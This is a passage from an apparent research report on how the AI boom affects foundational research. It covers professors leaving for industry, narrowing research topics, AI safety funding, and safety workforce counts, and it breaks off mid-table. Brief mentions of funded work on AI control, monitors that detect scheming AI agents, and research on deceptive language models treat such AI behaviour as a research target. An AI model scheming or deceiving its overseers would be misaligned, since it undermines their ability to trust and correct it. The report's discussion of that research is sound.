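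The fourth premise, that applied work does not make up the loss, is weak if the aim is a machine that can use language. Shared tests helped neural networks win acceptance. Church and Liberman report a suggestion that researchers had been slow to appreciate the networks because they had no way to check whether the idea worked. But that acceptance also depended on Hinton and others, who had kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable. If everyone had gone after the easy gains, researchers would have had less to discover through the shared tests. The wait was also long. Speech experts surveyed in 1997 and again in 2003 expected various advances to take another ten years.

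The premise holds up much better if the aim is to explain language. Pierce had warned that this sort of pattern matching was "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science", and Church and Liberman worry that papers now report better scores with less insight. Their example is BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It splits the unfamiliar word "unidirectional" into "un", "idi", "re", "ction" and "al", where a linguist would see "uni" and "directional". The model can be useful without representing how English speakers form words.

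Linguists also still want to know how children learn a language from far less material than a language model needs, and why unrelated languages have so many patterns in common. One topic that Church feared students would never hear about is the limits on how people form questions. An English speaker can say "What did she say that he bought?" but not "What did she meet the man who bought?", although the intended meaning is clear enough. A language model can learn from examples to avoid the second question, but linguists still disagree about why it is bad.

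## The deep-learning boom: professors leaving universities and topics narrowing

In the 2010s, neural networks became worth a great deal of money. Researchers called the technique *deep learning* because the networks now had many layers. Graphics chips designed for video games were well suited to training them, and internet companies had collected enormous amounts of text and images to use as training data.

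This boom is much better documented than the earlier ones. AI researchers usually post their papers online with their employers' names on them, so economists can follow thousands of people from job to job and compare what universities and companies work on. Most of the detailed studies use data that end by about 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some of the trends they found have since reversed.

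### Who left the universities

In 2017, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of "a giant sucking sound of academics going into industry". Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. Some kept a part-time university post. Pay was an obvious attraction. In 2016, OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid the researcher Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million.

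CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from 2021 data that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. For a group of that size, 211 departures in 15 years would average about 1.6% a year. The rate was probably well above that by the end of the period, because departures had become much more common.

To see how the departures affected students, Gofman and Jin identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. They tested whether universities that lost more AI professors later produced fewer founders. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured professors was associated with nearly 5% fewer founders among students who graduated four to six years later. Those founders' start-ups also raised about 20% less early funding.

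Departures in the three years before graduation made no significant difference. Gofman and Jin concluded that students who arrived after a professor left missed the knowledge that professor would have taught, while earlier students had already learned some of it. A general decline at the affected universities is a less likely explanation, because their graduates founded as many other information-technology start-ups as before.

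These results are about start-ups, and founding a start-up is usually applied work. Some of the students who would otherwise have founded start-ups may have gone into research instead, which would have helped with the open problems. Gofman and Jin's explanation suggests otherwise, since a student who has learned too little about deep learning to start a company is also badly prepared to do research on it. But they did not measure the effect on research. They also did not find that the affected universities attracted weaker doctoral students, as measured by how many had won prestigious AI fellowships.

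### What happened to those who moved

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues followed a much larger group in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). They collected 786,118 AI papers published since 2000 and used the listed affiliations to work out where each author was employed. They could follow 60,701 researchers for at least five years. Of these, 4,751 (8%) began at a university and later moved to a company. Researchers also moved from companies to universities, but in smaller numbers.

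Researchers who moved to industry had about three times as many citations as those who spent their whole careers in universities. Deep-learning researchers were about 76% more likely than others to move in a given year. The difference fell to 19% once Jurowetzki and colleagues controlled for citations, output and collaborators, which suggests that companies were largely looking for influential researchers.

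To estimate what would have happened if these people had stayed, the team paired each of them with a researcher who remained at a university, had the same length of career, and was alike in field, gender, output and citations. After moving, researchers gained about eight percentage points on their counterparts in the yearly citation ranking. That lead then shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would take roughly ten years to disappear.

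This study comes closest, among those of this boom, to measuring what was lost compared with what would have happened had the researchers stayed in universities, and it found a gain for the first decade. But companies may have recognised promise that the matching did not account for, and citations measure foundational work as poorly here as they did for the life scientists. Jurowetzki and colleagues left the question of whether the movers had changed topics to future research.

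The method also depends on people continuing to publish. It would miss the move of anyone who joined a company and never published again, even though published research would lose all of that person's future work.

### Too few professors, or too few posts?

CSET doubted that companies were the main reason universities had too few people to teach computer science. Between 2011 and 2020, student numbers in the departments it examined tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262, while faculty numbers rose by only 43%, so the number of students per faculty member doubled, from 14 to 29. Yet tenure-track faculty grew by 27%, and the number of new doctorates entering academic jobs each year stayed roughly constant. CSET concluded that universities had not created enough posts, and that tight budgets might prevent them from doing so.

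This argument works better for teaching than for research. Many people can teach an introductory course, but a university that loses a leading specialist may not find another. CSET also had to use figures for all of computer science instead of AI alone. Even so, its figures suggest that the boom can hinder research even when professors stay. A professor with twice as many students has less time for open problems, unless the university hires other people to teach them. Universities did some of this hiring, tripling their full-time teaching staff outside the tenure track.

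More recent figures also cast doubt on a continuing exodus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, includes data on the first jobs of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. The shares in the table leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
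| Academic jobs | 72 | 42 | 61 | 79 | 145 |
| Industry jobs | 76 | 77 | 153 | 280 | 288 |
| Industry share | 49% | 63% | 70% | 77% | 65% |

Industry's share of these graduates rose from about half in 2010 to more than three-quarters in 2022, but universities also hired slightly more of them in 2022 than in 2010. University hiring had fallen sharply by 2015. Companies can't have caused that drop by hiring more graduates, because they hired only one more in 2015 than in 2010.

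Between 2022 and 2024, the total grew by 80, and 66 of those were academic jobs. The number of new AI doctorates had also roughly doubled since 2020. This fits the older pattern, in which the supply of trained people catches up several years after demand rises, and it weakens the premise that they are scarce now. However, the figures do not separate permanent professorships from temporary posts, or show which graduates chose universities and what they work on.

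In CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers all of computing in North America, 90% of the departments that replied lost at least one faculty member in 2025. Among the departments that CRA tracks over time, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% and the number of full professors by 5.4%. Some of those who left will have retired or moved to other universities, so the figures are a poor measure of how many joined companies. The departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year.

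### Did the range of topics narrow?

A field can lose variety without losing researchers if they all start working on the same things, which was Llion Jones's complaint. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, had already looked for signs of this. They argued that a field needs alternatives in case its main method turns out to have serious faults. An individual researcher has little reason to work on an unpopular alternative, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

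They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online repository where researchers share work before peer review, and picked out those on AI. A program then grouped words that tended to occur in the same abstracts, producing more than 550 usable topics, such as medical scans and recommendation systems.

Klinger and colleagues measured diversity in three ways. One of them, the *Rao-Stirling index*, takes account of both how evenly papers are spread over topics and how different the topics are:

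D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is small if the two often occur in the same papers. If each paper has one topic and each pair of topics is counted in both orders, D is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

A hypothetical field has three topics: images, language and logic. Many papers combine images and language, so the distance between those two is 0.3, while logic is 0.9 from both. Before a boom, 40% of papers are about images, 30% language and 30% logic. Images and language contribute 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 to the index. Images and logic contribute 0.216, and language and logic contribute 0.162, so the index is 0.45. The table compares this with the same field after the boom.

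| | Images | Language | Logic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 100 papers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.45 |
| After, 1,000 papers | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.28 |

Diversity has fallen by more than a third, yet there are more than three times as many papers on logic.

The real field did not narrow nearly as much as this. Diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers found new uses for deep learning, and stagnated from 2017, as measured by the Rao-Stirling index and by how evenly papers were spread across topics. The third measure, which considers only how different the topics are and not how many papers each has, mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of AI and another way of finding topics, though diversity declined in some cases.

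Stagnation is a much weaker finding than narrowing, especially in a field growing this fast. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018. If diversity stays level while the number of papers multiplies, most topics are probably getting more papers than before. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. Topics connected with older symbolic methods did lose share, though, so some people had reason to feel left behind.

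### Companies and their university partners

Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than everyone else. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. The evidence was weaker when they compared individual organisations and adjusted for their size, and many of those estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

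MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon also appeared to have some of the least diverse research for their size, along with Google and Microsoft, though these estimates were imprecise too. These universities worked closely with companies. The universities and companies may have influenced each other, or both may have concentrated on whatever seemed most promising.

Research can narrow to fewer topics without neglecting foundational problems. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising and recommendation systems, but also about *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network go wrong. Why networks are so easy to fool is a good candidate for a foundational problem. Universities wrote relatively more about medical scans, hospitals and epidemics, and much of that work is applied. Moving a researcher from medical scans to adversarial examples could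 therefore make the field less diverse but its research more foundational.

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined whether academics were adopting the habits of companies. The sample contained 9,253 papers from a website that links AI papers to their code. They covered four areas, including expert systems as an example of a declining one. About 80% had only authors from universities and other public or non-profit bodies, 5% had only company authors, and the rest had both.

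Houssard measured topic diversity with entropy and drew samples of equal size so that the larger number of academic papers would not distort the result. The academic papers covered a wider range of topics. Papers with a company author also tended to combine topics in more conventional ways, and mixed teams resembled company teams more than they resembled purely academic ones.

Professors who already shared a company's interests were probably more likely to work with it. Houssard did not compare the same professors before and after they worked with a company, so we can't conclude that one colleague from a company is enough to change what professors work on. The sample also leaves out papers without public code, which may include a good deal of theory.

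Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied papers in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025 and calculated how many would have had both academic and company authors if people had teamed up at random. The actual number was well below that in every large subfield. Most academic AI research therefore still has no company co-author, although companies can influence it in other ways, such as through widely cited papers.

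Maganur and Kejriwal also found that the field kept growing after ChatGPT. The number of papers in the category rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Papers with only academic authors and papers with only company authors both increased about three and a half times, although more than a third of the papers in 2025 had no clear affiliation. Research on language grew especially quickly and overtook computer vision in 2023 and 2024.

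Part of this growth may have happened only because papers have become easier to produce. Maganur and Kejriwal cite some estimates that researchers used language models to help prepare more than 10% of recent papers in some venues.

### What companies publish

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described companies' growing role in AI research in a 2023 *Science* article. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, MIT IDE's notice about the article, lists computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers as the ingredients that industry had come to dominate. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

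That division has lasted. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 came from companies alone and one from a university, according to Stanford HAI. But universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and companies only 11.5%. The apparent importance of universities therefore depends on whether one counts models or papers, and neither count shows who is working on foundational problems.

The transformer is the best evidence that a researcher's move to a company isn't always a loss. Google researchers published the design in 2017. It was an important advance in basic research, and companies were using it in products almost immediately, so it belongs in Pasteur's box. Companies also released PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software many university researchers use to build their own neural networks. Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that companies let their researchers publish so much partly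 to attract people who cared about publishing.

However, a company can withdraw this freedom. In December 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after she disagreed with senior managers over a paper about the risks of large language models. The paper discussed biased training data, environmental impact and the models' limited understanding of language. Google was building its services around such models. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. One dispute can't show how often companies suppress research, but this one may have discouraged employees with similar doubts from raising them.

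Companies have since become more secretive about how they build their models. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or training time for several of their most expensive models.

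Companies also put less effort into formal publication. In Houssard's sample, 23.2% of purely academic papers had been formally published, compared with 14.3% of papers from mixed teams and 4.7% from companies. This is a difference in priorities rather than secrecy, because all of the papers were already online. Academics need publications for their careers, while company researchers can be selective about which papers they formally publish.

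Company secrecy makes the effect of the boom harder to measure. Studies that rely on papers miss unpublished work, so companies may do more foundational research than it appears. But other researchers can't check unpublished results or build on them, and several companies may spend years solving the same problem separately. If a company found a successor to the transformer today, outsiders might first learn about it from employees who changed jobs.

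## Who pays for AI safety research, and for which kind

AI safety research depended on a few wealthy donors until about 2023. Governments and investors have since begun funding it too, and AI companies pay for a lot of safety work. If the boom has shifted rewards to applied work, as the first premise requires, more of the new money should go to guardrails, testing and security than to foundational questions.

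A mid-2026 tally of published safety grants comes to about $128 million for 2014 to 2019, $59 million for 2020 and 2021, $242 million for 2022 and 2023, and $335 million since 2024, with almost nothing yet for 2026. Foundational research did not dominate even in the early years. Two grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $55 million to set up CSET and $30 million in general support for OpenAI, equal about two-thirds of the $128 million.

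### What donors pay for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

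The commitments for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, far more than the tally includes for all funders in those years. The tally is therefore a poor guide to recent totals, but it is still useful for earlier years and for individual programmes.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, has rough figures for the other donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and might direct $350 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, gave $35 million in 2025 and expected to give about the same in 2026. All the donors together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and might give $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because donors give to each other's funds.

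Most of Open Philanthropy's recorded grant money for technical AI safety in 2024 went to applied work. Of the $28 million total, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. That left about $9 million for everything else, including foundational research. Longterm Wiki also reports that the foundation's 2025 call for technical proposals was broader, with roughly $40 million for 21 research areas.

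One of the largest grants of 2026 went to foundational research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. Resolution develops mathematical theories of alignment and runs careful experiments to test them. It hopes either to find methods that deserve high confidence or to show why alignment is hard.

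Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution pays well above the usual university and non-profit salaries, but it can't match the shares that frontier labs offer.

In August 2023, several donors gave $143,000 through the funding platform Manifund to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how Timaeus later received $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* programme and eventually merged with Resolution. So at least one group working on foundational questions started after ChatGPT and grew quickly during the boom.

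Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Two other large grants are harder to classify. Redwood Research, known for its work on how to use a model safely even if it has the wrong aims (AI control), was to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, was to receive $68 million over three years.

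These four grants total $308 million, of which $170 million is mainly for foundational work. Foundational work probably gets a smaller share of Coefficient Giving's spending as a whole, because a funder chooses which grants to describe and the rest of its billion dollars may be divided quite differently. Still, the two foundational grants are many times larger than all its recorded technical grants for 2024 outside evaluation.

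### Government programmes

Governments seemed to overtake private donors in 2023. Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute (AISI), while Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together made about $88 million in safety grants that year. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union followed with their own programmes, and government funding in the tally now totals about $339 million.

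But many of these sums are announced budgets rather than payments. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years, and Australia's $19.7 million covers four. The government total also includes some private money that British officials distribute. Coefficient Giving committed more in 2024 and 2025 than all the government programmes in the tally combined, so any government lead did not last.

Much government money pays for evaluation, but Britain also funds two substantial programmes for foundational work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. The other, UK AISI's Alignment Project, has awarded £27 million to 60 projects. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them.

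One of these projects concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Many sets of weights may perform well, and researchers can't easily predict which set the optimiser will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from models that perform well but are misaligned. Predicting what the optimiser will reach is a foundational problem, even though it concerns how developers train today's models.

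The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are interested in what happens when designers can decide what a system remembers and forgets, which employers can't do with people. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

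AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, or about one in 13 of the original applications. The projects received an average of £450,000, so funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. Some of those proposals may have been weak, but a shortage of money, as well as a shortage of people, seems to have been holding back foundational research.

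That made the next round important. In February 2026, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that it would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The UK government's reasons for paying were partly commercial. At the launch in 2025, it argued that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust. A boom can therefore give governments a reason to pay for foundational research even if individual companies have little reason to.

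### What companies pay for

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company argued that outside researchers should pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one lab's plans, partly because today's methods may stop working as AI advances. It said its own researchers put much of their effort into methods that need advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that this work should be closely tied to building and releasing models.

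Nelson and Arrow would probably have expected this division. OpenAI's contribution is small for a company of its size, but it added about a quarter to the £21.4 million from the other funders.

Several AI companies also support the AI Safety Fund, which has provided about $10 million in grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's latest 11 recipients shared more than $5 million. Most of the funded work is applied. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats.

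Companies' spending on their own safety research could change this comparison, but no frontier lab publishes a safety budget divided by type of research. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety but gives no figure. A lab that had 100 safety researchers and spent $1 million a year on each, including computing, would spend $100 million a year, about three times the Alignment Project's total funding. If a fifth of that went to foundational problems, the lab would be one of the world's largest funders of such work. If all of it went to filters and monitors, foundational work's share of all safety funding would be much smaller than its share of public grants.

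Even a published budget might not show how much a company spends on safety research. If a team builds a classifier to stop a chatbot from helping with weapons, the company could count the cost as safety research, product development or security.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is easier to follow but still hard to classify. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it had given away about $41 million that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In December 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*).

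Much of this money is for medicine and other causes. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* described more than $130 million in grants for a programme that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models, but did not give each area's share. An equal split would put about $33 million into model safety. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend the model safety money on independent testing, industry standards and foundational research, and is hiring the first person to run that work, according to the job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

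Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and leads this programme, wrote that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He still considers the problem critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". That is a reasonable view of what society needs, but it means foundational work has to compete with more causes.

### Start-ups and their buyers

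Venture investors put at least $268 million into five safety and security start-ups. Among them, Protect AI, which secures machine-learning systems, raised $108.5 million. HiddenLayer raised $50 million to protect models from attack, Gray Swan $40 million for testing and security, and Lakera $20 million for products that include filters against malicious prompts.

The other $50 million went to Goodfire, which works on interpretability. The tally includes only about $1 million in grants labelled interpretability, although other grants probably funded some interpretability work. Investors may fund research on basic questions about neural networks if they think the answers will lead to something they can sell.

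Large security firms have also been buying guardrail companies. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $634.5 million, nearly six times what the start-up had raised. F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI in 2025. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and Check Point bought Lakera in 2025, but neither announced a price.

The two disclosed prices total about $815 million. Most of this money goes to founders, employees and investors who already owned shares, so it is evidence about rewards rather than research funding. The founder of a successful guardrail company can hope to sell it for hundreds of millions of dollars, while proving a theorem about alignment might bring a researcher a grant and perhaps a better job. The researcher's salary may have risen a great deal during the boom and still be far below what the founder might earn.

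### Comparing the two sides

The table sorts the main identifiable commitments, mostly from 2023 to 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with pounds converted at $1.25. The table leaves out the purchases and the part of Resolution's grant that is not yet certain.

| | Foundational | Guardrails, evaluation and security | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 108 | | |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 74 | | |
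| Alignment Project | 34 | | |
| Tsimerman's institute | 10 | | |
| Four security start-ups | | 219 | |
| Government and company grants for evaluation | | 49 | |
| Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants, 2024 | | 19 | |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | | | 130 |
| AISI's first budget | | | 125 |
| Redwood Research | | | 70 |
| Epoch AI | | | 68 |
| Goodfire | | | 50 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | | | 40 |
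| Canadian AI Safety Institute | | | 37 |
| NSF and Schmidt Sciences | | | 30 |
| **Total** | **226** | **287** | **550** |

Applied work receives more money than foundational work, but the uncertain cases add up to more than both combined. Some of these cases show how much the totals depend on how funding is labelled. The tally counts the Canadian institute's entire budget as money for evaluation, yet the research institute Amii (2026) reported that the Canadian programme was paying for two of Amii's projects in the Alignment Project. It also counts $10 million from Schmidt Sciences as evaluation, though the foundation announced the money as support for foundational research. In 2026 the foundation offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Such a project could produce a general theory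 of deception or a better monitor for one product.

The table doesn't include OpenAI's $1 billion offer of cybersecurity support, reported in September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). It consists of AI tools, training and technical help for essential services such as those in the United States, so it would mainly protect other organisations from attack. Including it would make the security side more than five times as large as the foundational one. The table also omits most of Coefficient Giving's spending, because the public totals don't divide it by type of research.

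This evidence moderately supports the first premise. Large financial rewards are much easier to find in applied work, and grants in 2024 strongly favoured evaluation. But the gap in research funding narrowed sharply in 2026. Without Coefficient Giving's two large foundational grants that year, foundational funding would have totalled $108 million, less than two-fifths of the applied total.

### Did the new money replace the old?

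Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants fell from a peak of about $82 million in 2021 to about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those years, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the boom drew money away. Some money went to policy instead. Recorded grants for AI governance rose from $3.6 million to $18.4 million over the same period, but that increase is less than half as large as the fall in technical grants.

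The collapse of another donor, the FTX Future Fund, makes it harder to compare grants before and after ChatGPT's release. The fund depended on a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, the month of the release. When the exchange failed, the fund expected to give away about $160 million across its causes and had named recipients for $18.7 million in AI safety grants. Simply comparing the two periods would wrongly attribute losses from the exchange's failure to the AI boom.

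The available figures suggest that, at least from 2025 onwards, commercial money mostly added to grants for foundational work rather than replacing them. Most of the start-ups that investors backed sell security products, which a charity would have had little reason to fund. The later grants also grew partly because of the boom. Coefficient Giving attributed its increase to faster AI progress, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenues and the prospect of new donors.

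Agent foundations is the field with the strongest evidence of a decline in funding. In 2020, Open Philanthropy granted $7.7 million over two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began. But by 2020 and 2021 donors were already turning towards research on large neural networks, which had come to look like the most likely route to powerful AI. MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. There were too few grants to date the decline precisely, but donors seem to have begun losing interest before ChatGPT was released. The success of deep learning may have caused this by making theories that ignored neural networks less persuasive, but the sale of chatbots can't have started it.

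The growing funding may be hard to spend well. Dozens of donors hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving. The post says that too few people can judge proposals and find others to fund, and that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation. Fast decisions help people start work, but a grantmaker in a hurry may find it easier to judge a proposed safety test than a theory that might take ten years to produce results.

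Much of the expected money also depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. If even a small part of that went to foundational research, it would exceed the total in the table's foundational research column. But a fall in the companies' value could shrink their shareholders' donations just as grantees such as Resolution needed new money. Basic AI research faced a similar danger when the expert-systems boom ended.

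## Where safety researchers work and what they are hired to do

The second premise is that there are too few capable people to fill both kinds of job. This should be easier to test in AI safety than in the expert-systems boom, because the field is small enough to count the people in it. But published counts differ widely because people don't agree on whom to include.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count. It lists 67 active organisations doing technical work, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff, and about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. The staff numbers are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research. A figure of 1,250 safety researchers that circulated in 2026 adds 150 people at UK AISI and ARIA's Safeguarded AI to this combined total. It therefore includes policy staff, and it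 may count some people twice, because the original count already included 75 people at AISI.

Sorting the 67 organisations by type of employer gives the following split.

| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers | 332 | 55% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

The number for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, is almost certainly too low. It consists of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The author included only teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work.

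*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), published by Bloomberg, gives a rough estimate of about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that about 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and notes that the estimate does not define safety work.

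Putting Olson's number into the table would raise the labs' share from 15% to 42%. Growth alone can't explain the gap between 15 and 200 people at OpenAI. Most of it probably comes from different definitions, and many of the extra people may work on filters, testing and misuse, which the narrower count would leave out. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an even wider estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks.

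The field has grown. The detailed count's author had estimated 300 technical staff and 100 others in 2022, so technical staff doubled in three years while the others increased fivefold. Technical work's share of the field fell from 75% to 55%, mostly because of growth in policy and advocacy rather than in product work. Some of the apparent growth comes from the later count including organisations that the earlier one missed.

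Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the only area where the count shows a fall in researchers. MIRI's ten researchers left the count when its technical programme closed in 2024, and the three remaining groups had eight people in total. But the count is a poor guide to foundational work as a whole. It includes only one person at ARIA, although about 50 mathematicians and engineers were working on Safeguarded AI, and it was too early to include Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people. It also puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability.

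### Many beginners, few supervisors

Many people want to join the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. By one estimate, fellowships in technical safety research will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff in the 2025 count.

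Most MATS graduates seem to stay in safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (Utilistrutil, 2024) covered 72 alumni, 46% of all alumni from the first four rounds, and found that 78% of the 72 were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. In a later MATS survey of 123 alumni, the share working at safety organisations ranged from half to more than 80% by round. The share at frontier labs ranged from 50% to 100%. Both ranges can be right only if the categories overlap, so the survey can't settle how many graduates the labs hire. People who had left the field were probably less likely to answer either survey.

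Few graduates appear to have moved into making models more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three such people, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. A quick check of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships found about 30 at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The surveys don't show how many of the others chose to work on guardrails and testing instead of open problems, which would be the more relevant loss for this report's question.

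Experienced researchers are much harder to find. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they needed. Employers lacked senior people who could supervise beginners, so they tended to hire only those who could already work independently.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people at the start of their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and many of the other titles did not indicate seniority. A year earlier, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board were for people with one to nine years of experience, but noted that employers often fill senior posts without advertising them.

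The scarcity premise therefore holds for experienced researchers but not for beginners. DARPA had a similar problem in 1983, when it could pay for more students but needed the existing professors to train them. A senior researcher who leaves an open problem to work on a product also stops supervising several beginners.

### Job advertisements

In June 2026, someone who runs a tracker of safety jobs wrote that employers were now mostly hiring for evaluation, misuse prevention and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but gave no counts. The best quantitative data come from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), which analysed advertisements that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. Staff at 80,000 Hours tagged each advertisement with the main skills it required, and many have more than one tag.

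Zurek sorted 1,700 of the advertisements by type of employer. Most of the rest came from organisations that did not clearly fit a category, including many small companies.

| Employer | Advertisements | Research skills | Most common other skill |
|---|---|---|---|
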